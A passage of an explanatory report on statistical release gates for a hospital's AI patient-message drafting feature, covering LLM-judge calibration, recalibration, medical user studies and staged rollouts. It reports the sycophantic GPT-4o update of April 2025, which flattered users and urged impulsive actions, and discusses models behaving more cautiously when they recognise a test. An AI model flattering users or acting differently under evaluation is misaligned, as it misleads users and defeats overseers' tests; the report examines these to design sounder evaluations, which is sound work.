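1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the hospital, ρ² is about 0.25, so 250 labels could give at most the precision of about 336, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of drafts.

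Dorner and colleagues also prove that this factor can't exceed two when the judge agrees with the human labels less often than the feature succeeds at its task. The hospital meets this condition, because its judge is right about roughly 95% of drafts, while nearly 98% of the drafts are good. In experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

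The limit of two doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task. Checking whether a draft contains an instruction to call an ambulance is easier than writing a good reply, so a judge asked only to check for that instruction might save more labels than one asked whether the whole draft is safe. Choosing which drafts to label, instead of sampling them uniformly, can also save labels.

Rare failures are particularly hard to measure with a judge. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a judge that detects 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable cases beats human labels alone only when the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%, even with unlimited judge-graded cases. With 99% detection and 1% false alarms, the lower limit is still about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat human labels alone on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots,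 though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

### A test that limits unsafe releases

A release gate checks whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that treats the candidate as exceeding the limit unless the evidence shows otherwise. The test is designed to pass an unsafe model no more than 5% of the time, and it allows for uncertainty about the judge.

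For a limit L, the test first calculates the flagged share that it would expect from a candidate whose failure rate is exactly L:

e = a + (d − a) × L

It then lowers this figure to get the threshold:

e − 1.645 × √( e(1 − e)/n + L² × d(1 − d)/k + (1 − L)² × a(1 − a)/g )

The candidate passes only if the judge flags a smaller share than the threshold. With few human labels, the square root is large, so the threshold is strict.

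If the hospital sets a limit of 5%, the judge would be expected to flag 9.25% of drafts at that limit, and the threshold for passing is 6.6%. The judge flagged 7%, so the candidate doesn't pass, even though its corrected failure rate is 2.4%. If its true failure rate is also 2.4%, it would pass this test about 40% of the time, compared with about 63% if clinicians labelled 250 random drafts and no judge were used.

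The test is even less useful for a stricter limit. With a limit of 1%, the threshold is 3.2%, but the judge would flag about 5% of drafts even from a perfect candidate. Human labels alone could show that a candidate meets this limit if 299 random drafts had no failures, by the zero-failure bound.

Feng and colleagues give a condition for when the judge is worth using. With many judge-graded drafts and a random calibration sample, their test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a good candidate only if

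(d − a)² > [ L² × d(1 − d)/r + (1 − L)² × a(1 − a)/(1 − r) ] / ( r(1 − r) )

For the hospital, with a limit of 5%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is about 2.3, so human labels do better. The judge would do better only if its false-alarm rate fell from 5% to below about 0.9%. If the feature failed 20% of the time and the limit were 25%, the same judge would be worth using.

In the experiments, which covered toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, prediction-powered inference usually passed more good models than this test did. The test does, however, link a judge's error rates directly to the decision, which helps a team choose a judge. A team that picks the best of several judges must measure the winner's error rates on fresh labels, because some of that judge's apparent advantage will be luck.

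The 5% guarantee is also only approximate, because the proof allows an extra error that shrinks as the number of labels grows. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor for very small calibration sets or rare failures. For critical failures, the hospital should use exact bounds on human-confirmed results.

### When error rates don't carry over

All these calculations assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration set and in the test. A new version may write longer drafts or fail in new ways, so the old rates may no longer apply. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error. In the terms used here, it is

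[ r × (change in detection rate) + (1 − r) × (change in false-alarm rate) ] / (d − a)

Suppose the candidate and the baseline both fail 2.4% of the time, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 7% on the candidate's longer drafts instead of 5%. Using the old rate, the hospital would calculate a failure rate of about 4.6% for the candidate and might block it unnecessarily. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the candidate fails 4.7% of the time, but the judge catches only half of its unfamiliar failures, the corrected rate would be about 2.5%, close to the baseline's 2.4%, even though the candidate fails about twice as often.

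*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this problem on real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to maths and biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Shared" means one set of judge error rates was used for both models. For the last two columns, the judge was measured separately on each model, which takes twice as many labels.

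| Subject and judge | True gap | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |
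| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

When the correction used the same judge error rates for both models, it favored the wrong model in biology with high confidence, and its error was larger than that of the raw scores. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large as the judge, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but it made the Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

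Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J for each version, along with the difference between the two and its interval. If the difference is clear, the versions shouldn't share error rates. Sharing them can still mislead when there is no clear difference, as in the maths results, where the shared correction showed a gap that barely existed. To check J for the candidate, the hospital has to label some of the candidate's drafts anyway, so reusing old labels avoids much less work.

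Correcting results for a subset of cases has the same problem. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied judges' overall error rates to subsets that were easier than average, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%. The hospital's emergencies may be harder than its routine messages, and the overall rates could then make the candidate look safer on emergencies than it is.

A judge's error rate can also vary with the length of the run it grades. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that graded software agents working on websites. Among the shortest third of runs, the judges wrongly failed 12% to 16% of the successful ones, compared with 52% to 82% among the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the difference.

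Measuring the judge separately for every kind of case takes many labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, each of 48 combinations of length, task and tool use needed at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, only 21% of the cases belonged to a combination with enough labels, and with 4,800 labels, 80% did. The hospital would do better to pick a few kinds of case where errors are dangerous and collect enough labels for those.

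*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when a judge compares pairs of answers, its verdicts alone can't separate the quality of an answer from the judge's preferences in presentation. More unlabelled data can't solve this problem, but evaluators can use a few trusted labels to test whether a proposed correction is right. In theory, they could estimate the error rates of three judges without human labels, but only if the judges made their mistakes independently, which they rarely do.

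### Judges that abstain

Another approach is to let the judge decide only the cases where its uncertainty is low, and to limit its errors on those. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a method of this kind for checking factual answers. The judge gives a verdict, and the method estimates its uncertainty from the spread of its word probabilities. If the uncertainty is too high, the judge searches the web and tries again. If it is still too high, the judge abstains and leaves the case for a person.

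The method uses labelled cases to set the two cut-offs for uncertainty. For each possible pair, it counts the verdicts the judge would give and how many would be wrong, then calculates a 95% upper bound on the error rate. It picks the pair that lets the judge decide the most cases while keeping the bound below the chosen limit.

Across four sets of 2,000 questions, with half the questions used to set the cut-offs, the average error rate stayed at or below the limit. Staying within the limit meant leaving some cases undecided. The table shows the share of cases that one judge, Qwen3-14B, decided when it graded answers from the smaller Qwen3-8B.

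| Question set | Errors limited to 5% | Errors limited to 10% | Errors limited to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% |

Web searches made a large difference. Without them, the judge decided only 35% of cases on HotpotQA with a 20% limit. The cut-offs still worked when the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, although more than half of the top results had changed.

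The proof of the guarantee covers only a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, but the method searches through many pairs and keeps the best. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. In the main results, another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the error rates do not measure disagreement with people.

A limit on all errors would also give the hospital little protection, because a judge that passes everything would meet a 5% limit if only 2.4% of drafts are failures. The hospital needs a separate limit on failures among the drafts that the judge passes. Clinicians also have to grade the drafts on which the judge abstains, and the gate has to count them. Dorner and colleagues warn that abstaining can bias the results if it is related to how well the model performs, as it would be if the judge were least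 certain about the worst drafts.

### When to recalibrate

The hospital has to measure the judge again whenever the judge, the feature or the definition of a failure changes, but doing so doesn't always require new human labels.

| What changed | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or grading prompt | Run the new judge on the drafts that clinicians have already labelled |
| The feature's model, prompt or sources | Have clinicians label a sample of the new drafts |
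| The definition of a failure | Have clinicians regrade the old drafts, then run the judge on them again |
| The mix of patients' messages | Check the judge's error rates in each important slice |

To catch unannounced updates to the judge's model, the hospital can run the judge on the same labelled drafts every week, which costs little, and investigate if its verdicts change more than they usually do between runs.

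The safest way to handle a new candidate is to audit a random sample of its own drafts. Each draft has a known chance of going to a clinician, and the hospital weights each failure by the inverse of that chance, as in importance sampling. Suppose clinicians grade all 140 flagged drafts and a random tenth of the other 1,860, or 326 drafts in total. Each failure then counts once if the draft was flagged and ten times if it wasn't. If the clinicians confirm 42 of the flagged drafts as failures and find none in the rest of the sample, the estimated failure rate is 42 out of 2,000, or 2.1%.

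As many as 28 of the unflagged drafts could still be failures, because the sample would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). The total would then be no more than about 70, or 3.5% of the drafts. This result doesn't depend on the judge's old error rates, since the judge only helped the clinicians find failures faster.

Ameur and colleagues tested a more elaborate version that also uses a model's predictions to reduce uncertainty. On four simulated agents, correcting with shared error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

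The clinicians shouldn't know which drafts the judge flagged. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with the judge. Mixing flagged and unflagged drafts would avoid the problem.

As in the tests for critical failures, the hospital should decide how many drafts to audit before it starts. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 simulated cases, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, which is designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5% of runs, but its intervals were wider. This method also requires the candidate to stay the same throughout the audit, so the hospital has to start again if an engineer changes the prompt.

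## Whether passing the gate predicts safe use

A gate can accurately measure the failure rate on its test cases and still predict poorly what happens to patients. A pass predicts safe use only if the test cases resemble the messages patients really send, the grades capture the harms that matter, and the candidate passed because it is good at the task rather than because of how the hospital ran the test. For example, if the hospital's test emergencies were all written in neat, complete sentences, a pass would be weak evidence that the candidate can handle messages from patients who type in fragments on a phone.

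### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

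The other evidence was mostly favourable. The model generally did well in tests of skills and behaviour on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The only warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off or worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had reacted positively.

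Those reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI counts the same kind of rating in its A/B tests. A model trained to please raters will probably get good ratings, whether or not pleasing them is good for them. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

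The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of full use, OpenAI could see a problem that its review process had missed. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

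### Concerns that nobody has measured

The most far-reaching promise was to block releases based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. The argument for this is that a gate can only measure the failures its designers thought of, and a person who reads the outputs may notice a new one.

The objection is that blocking a release because testers feel uneasy makes the gate arbitrary. Engineers can't fix a problem described only as "slightly off", and anyone who dislikes a version can claim to feel uneasy about it. The rule against inventing a standard after seeing the results applies to blocking a release as well as approving one. Hindsight also makes the testers' judgment look better than it may have been. OpenAI had released several major GPT-4o updates in the previous year, and in its account it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about a version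 that turned out to be fine.

A hospital can meet most of this objection by delaying a candidate's release when a tester raises an unmeasured concern, without letting that concern block it permanently. The tester would have to describe the problem and attach drafts that show it. The team would then have a week, say, to build a test for it, after which the medical director would decide and record the reasons. The hospital would set this procedure in advance, even though it can't predict the concerns. It should never release a candidate that has failed a threshold because a tester had a good impression of it.

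Such holds are worthwhile even if most are false alarms. If an unsafe release is again assumed to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a hold is the better choice whenever the chance of real danger is above about 5%. The hospital should record every hold and its outcome, so that it can see whether more than 5% of its testers' holds involve real danger. In OpenAI's case a short hold might have been enough, because the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but two evaluations had measured that model's decline, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether the company would now act on impressions alone.

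### Test scores and results with patients

The clearest evidence that good test scores may not carry over to real users comes from a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Each participant received descriptions of medical problems to imagine having at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

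Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

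Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those users added more later. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, since the models gave an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

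Tests without human participants did not reliably predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real participants and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores were only weakly related to how well real participants chose a level of care, and unrelated to how well they identified conditions.

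The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, without the fear or pain of a real illness. The result is still a warning for the hospital, because its candidate might do well on complete messages and badly on the ones patients actually write.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague or misleading account and a usable description of the problem. It argues that a benchmark of well-formed cases cannot support claims about how well a model closes this gap, and proposes checking whether the model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. The hospital could add both checks to its criteria. A draft that asks a sensible question may be better than one that confidently answers an incomplete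 message, provided the patient can safely wait for another exchange.

An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated an earlier test of how well models judge urgency. Five newer models averaged 63.6% on exam-style questions and 70.1% when the same cases were written like patient messages. The size and direction of the gap evidently depend on the test, so the hospital can't correct its scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

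Experts and patients may also value different things. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 US adults used either an assistant designed to prepare them for a medical appointment or a plain chatbot built on the same model. Clinicians who didn't know which was which preferred the assistant. Patients also preferred it, and their reported preparedness was about 17 percentage points higher with it. But across conversations, clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated. The hospital therefore can't assume that patients will understand a reply because its clinicians approve of it. It could show some approved replies to volunteers and ask what they would do next.

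### Repeated attempts at the gate

A pass also means less if the team needed many attempts to get it. If a gate passes a bad version 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%

The problem is worse with small tests. A feature that misses one emergency in 100 has a 45% chance of missing none in a single test of 80 emergencies. With three attempts, each on 80 new emergencies, its chance of at least one result with no misses rises to 83%.

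In practice, teams often reuse the same cases, so the attempts are not independent, but reuse creates a different problem, overfitting, in which a system improves more on the test than at the task. Suppose the candidate fails on a message about an aching arm, and an engineer adds an instruction about aching arms to the prompt. The score rises, but the candidate may be no better with patients who mention a tight jaw.

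Overfitting can happen even if nobody looks at the failures. For example, a team might try 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 92.5% on emergencies, and keep the one with the best score. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the chosen prompt will fail only about two of the 80 test emergencies on average, instead of the six expected from its true rate.

The usual protection is a test set that the developers never see. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use one to decide how much of an AI agent's work people need to review. They chose the settings with 375 cases and tested them on another 375. If a system fails, its settings may not be adjusted to suit the second set, and any later change requires new cases. When they picked settings that only just met the target on the first set, 46% qualified on the second. When they required an extra five points on the first set,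 95% did. Overfitting explains only part of that difference, because qualifying on the second set also requires a statistical lower bound above the target, which a system right at the target would usually miss.

The hospital has too few emergencies to split between development and a hidden test set. If it hid 40 of the 80, a test with no failures would only show that the failure rate is probably below 7.2%, compared with 3.7% for all 80. But about 20 new emergencies arrive every week, so someone outside the development team could assemble a fresh hidden set every four weeks. After each test, the engineers could study the failures and keep those messages for development. The hospital would be limited to one attempt a month.

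A gate should count the attempts made to pass it. To keep the chance of passing a bad version at 5% over ten attempts, each attempt can have a chance of only about 0.5%. A test with no failures would then need 5,296 cases, instead of 2,995, to show a failure rate below 0.1%. However, a strict limit on retries can delay a version that the engineers have actually fixed.

### Models that recognise a test

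Hidden cases don't help if the model can detect that they are tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the exhaust controls fully only during them. A language model could behave differently in tests without being deliberately programmed to, because if its training rewarded caution on many exam-like cases, it may respond more cautiously to anything that looks like an exam. Triage scores changed between exam-style and patient-style questions, which shows that format alone can affect results, but not that the models detected a test.

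A model that is careful whenever it detects a test could pass 10,000 test cases and still miss 1% of emergencies in real use. Adding more cases wouldn't fix this, so the hospital has to make its tests hard to distinguish from real use. It could use real messages with the names replaced by realistic ones, keep the typing errors, and send everything through the same software as live messages. To check the result, it could mix test messages with real ones and ask the model to sort them. If the model does much better than chance, the test is recognisable. A poor score is weaker evidence that the test is hard to recognise, because a model may respond to a cue without being able to identify it when asked.

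The hospital can also run the candidate on live messages without showing anyone the drafts until the clinicians have replied. If the candidate fails more often on these messages than on the test set, the test is unrealistic in some way, whether or not the model recognised it as a test.

### What each stage of a release can detect

Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions, which began in October 2026, has unusually explicit release stages. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with Nolla Health's app, which can then prescribe a topical treatment. Severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

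ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, the system prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same stages, but with only one physician in the first and different review intervals.

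The table shows the chance that reviewers would see at least one example of a problem, assuming each patient has one prescription and reviewers always recognise the problem.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Problem in 1 in 100 cases | Problem in 1 in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before prescribing | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| Review after prescribing | 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 10% sample, per 1,000 prescriptions | 100 | 63% | 10% |

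The first stage can detect common mistakes before they reach anyone. It can't show that serious harm is rare, and a lack of adverse events is partly due to the physicians, who can stop a bad prescription. The second stage shows what happens without that protection, but it is still too small to find most one-in-1,000 problems. The third could eventually find rare harms through patients' reports of side effects, but only after the harm has happened. The first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks, so they could also miss a harm that takes several months to appear.

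The 95% agreement threshold is a coarse measure with only 100 patients. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% has a 6% chance of reaching it, and one with a true rate of 96%, close to what Nolla Health reports from earlier cases, has a 21% chance of falling short. A dangerous choice of drug also counts the same as a debatable one. And if the physicians see only the app's photos and answers, they may make the same mistake as the system when those leave out something important.

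These limits are more tolerable for acne than they would be for chest pain. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatment plans and offers no oral drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter requirements for another pilot, which renews psychiatric medication. Physicians check the first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They check the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. The higher threshold makes sense once physicians stop checking in advance, because each remaining error is then more likely to reach a patient. This system must also hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

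A state can permit a pilot without finding that the product is safe. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Nolla Health, states that it is not an endorsement and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, also asks whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device, since a state can't waive federal law.

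Someone must also have the authority to stop a release between stages. Utah has let another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions with AI since January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to object in April. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care, but the state's AI office found the system safe and declined to suspend it. The office may have been right, but the dispute shows why a hospital should decide who can pause a release before the first stage begins.

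A first stage can be more cautious still. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), safety supervisors watched every conversation patients had with a chatbot called AMIE before urgent care appointments. The supervisors could stop a conversation under criteria set in advance, but never needed to. The study shows that such a stage is workable, but it had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence of how AMIE compares with ordinary care.

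For the hospital, a hidden trial on live messages would be more likely to detect a rare fault than a small release would. If a tenth of its clinicians used the candidate for eight weeks, they would handle about 16 emergencies, and a fault that affects one emergency in 100 would have only a 15% chance of appearing. If the candidate instead drafted unseen replies to every message over the same period, those would include about 160 emergencies, and the chance would rise to 80%. But only the small release can show whether clinicians correct the bad drafts. The hospital therefore needs both, and it has to look for harm directly in each. OpenAI's A/B test was also a small release, but it mainly measured whether users were pleased.

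### Releasing only some of the cases

A feature that isn't reliable enough to work alone may still be useful if it handles some cases and passes the rest to people. READY, the method in *READY or Not*, looks for the cheapest way to do this that still meets a target. The system gives its confidence in each answer, and a person reviews every answer below a cut-off. Let c be the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Then

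reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the systems to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the confidence scores did this, so testing accuracy can't replace testing the scores.

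A system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% with people reviewing 10.9% of its answers, but it failed because its lower bound, 72.5%, was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left no workable cut-off, so it qualified only when people reviewed every answer.

The results depend on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. The study didn't measure this, and reviewers may do worse on cases that are hard for a system. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right only 67.7% of the time. The same assumption means that no combination of system and reviewers can be more than 90% reliable. At a target of 85%, people had to review over 90% of every system's answers, but this follows almost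 automatically from the method, which requires an extra five points on the first set of cases. That raises the target there to 90%, which only the reviewers could reach.

A target of 76% is also far too low for patient messages. The published figures imply that about one in six of the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review was wrong. READY allows an extra limit on severe errors, which a hospital would need.

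The hospital's clinicians currently read every draft, so READY's approach would matter if the hospital wanted to send some routine replies automatically. The candidate failed 54 of the 1,800 routine test messages. If the cut-off sent 90% of those failures to a clinician, about five bad replies would go out unread. That might be acceptable for questions about parking, but some messages that look routine are not. The hospital would have to test the cut-off on messages like the one that mentions chest pain only in its last line, because a system that misses the pain may assign high confidence to its answer about parking.
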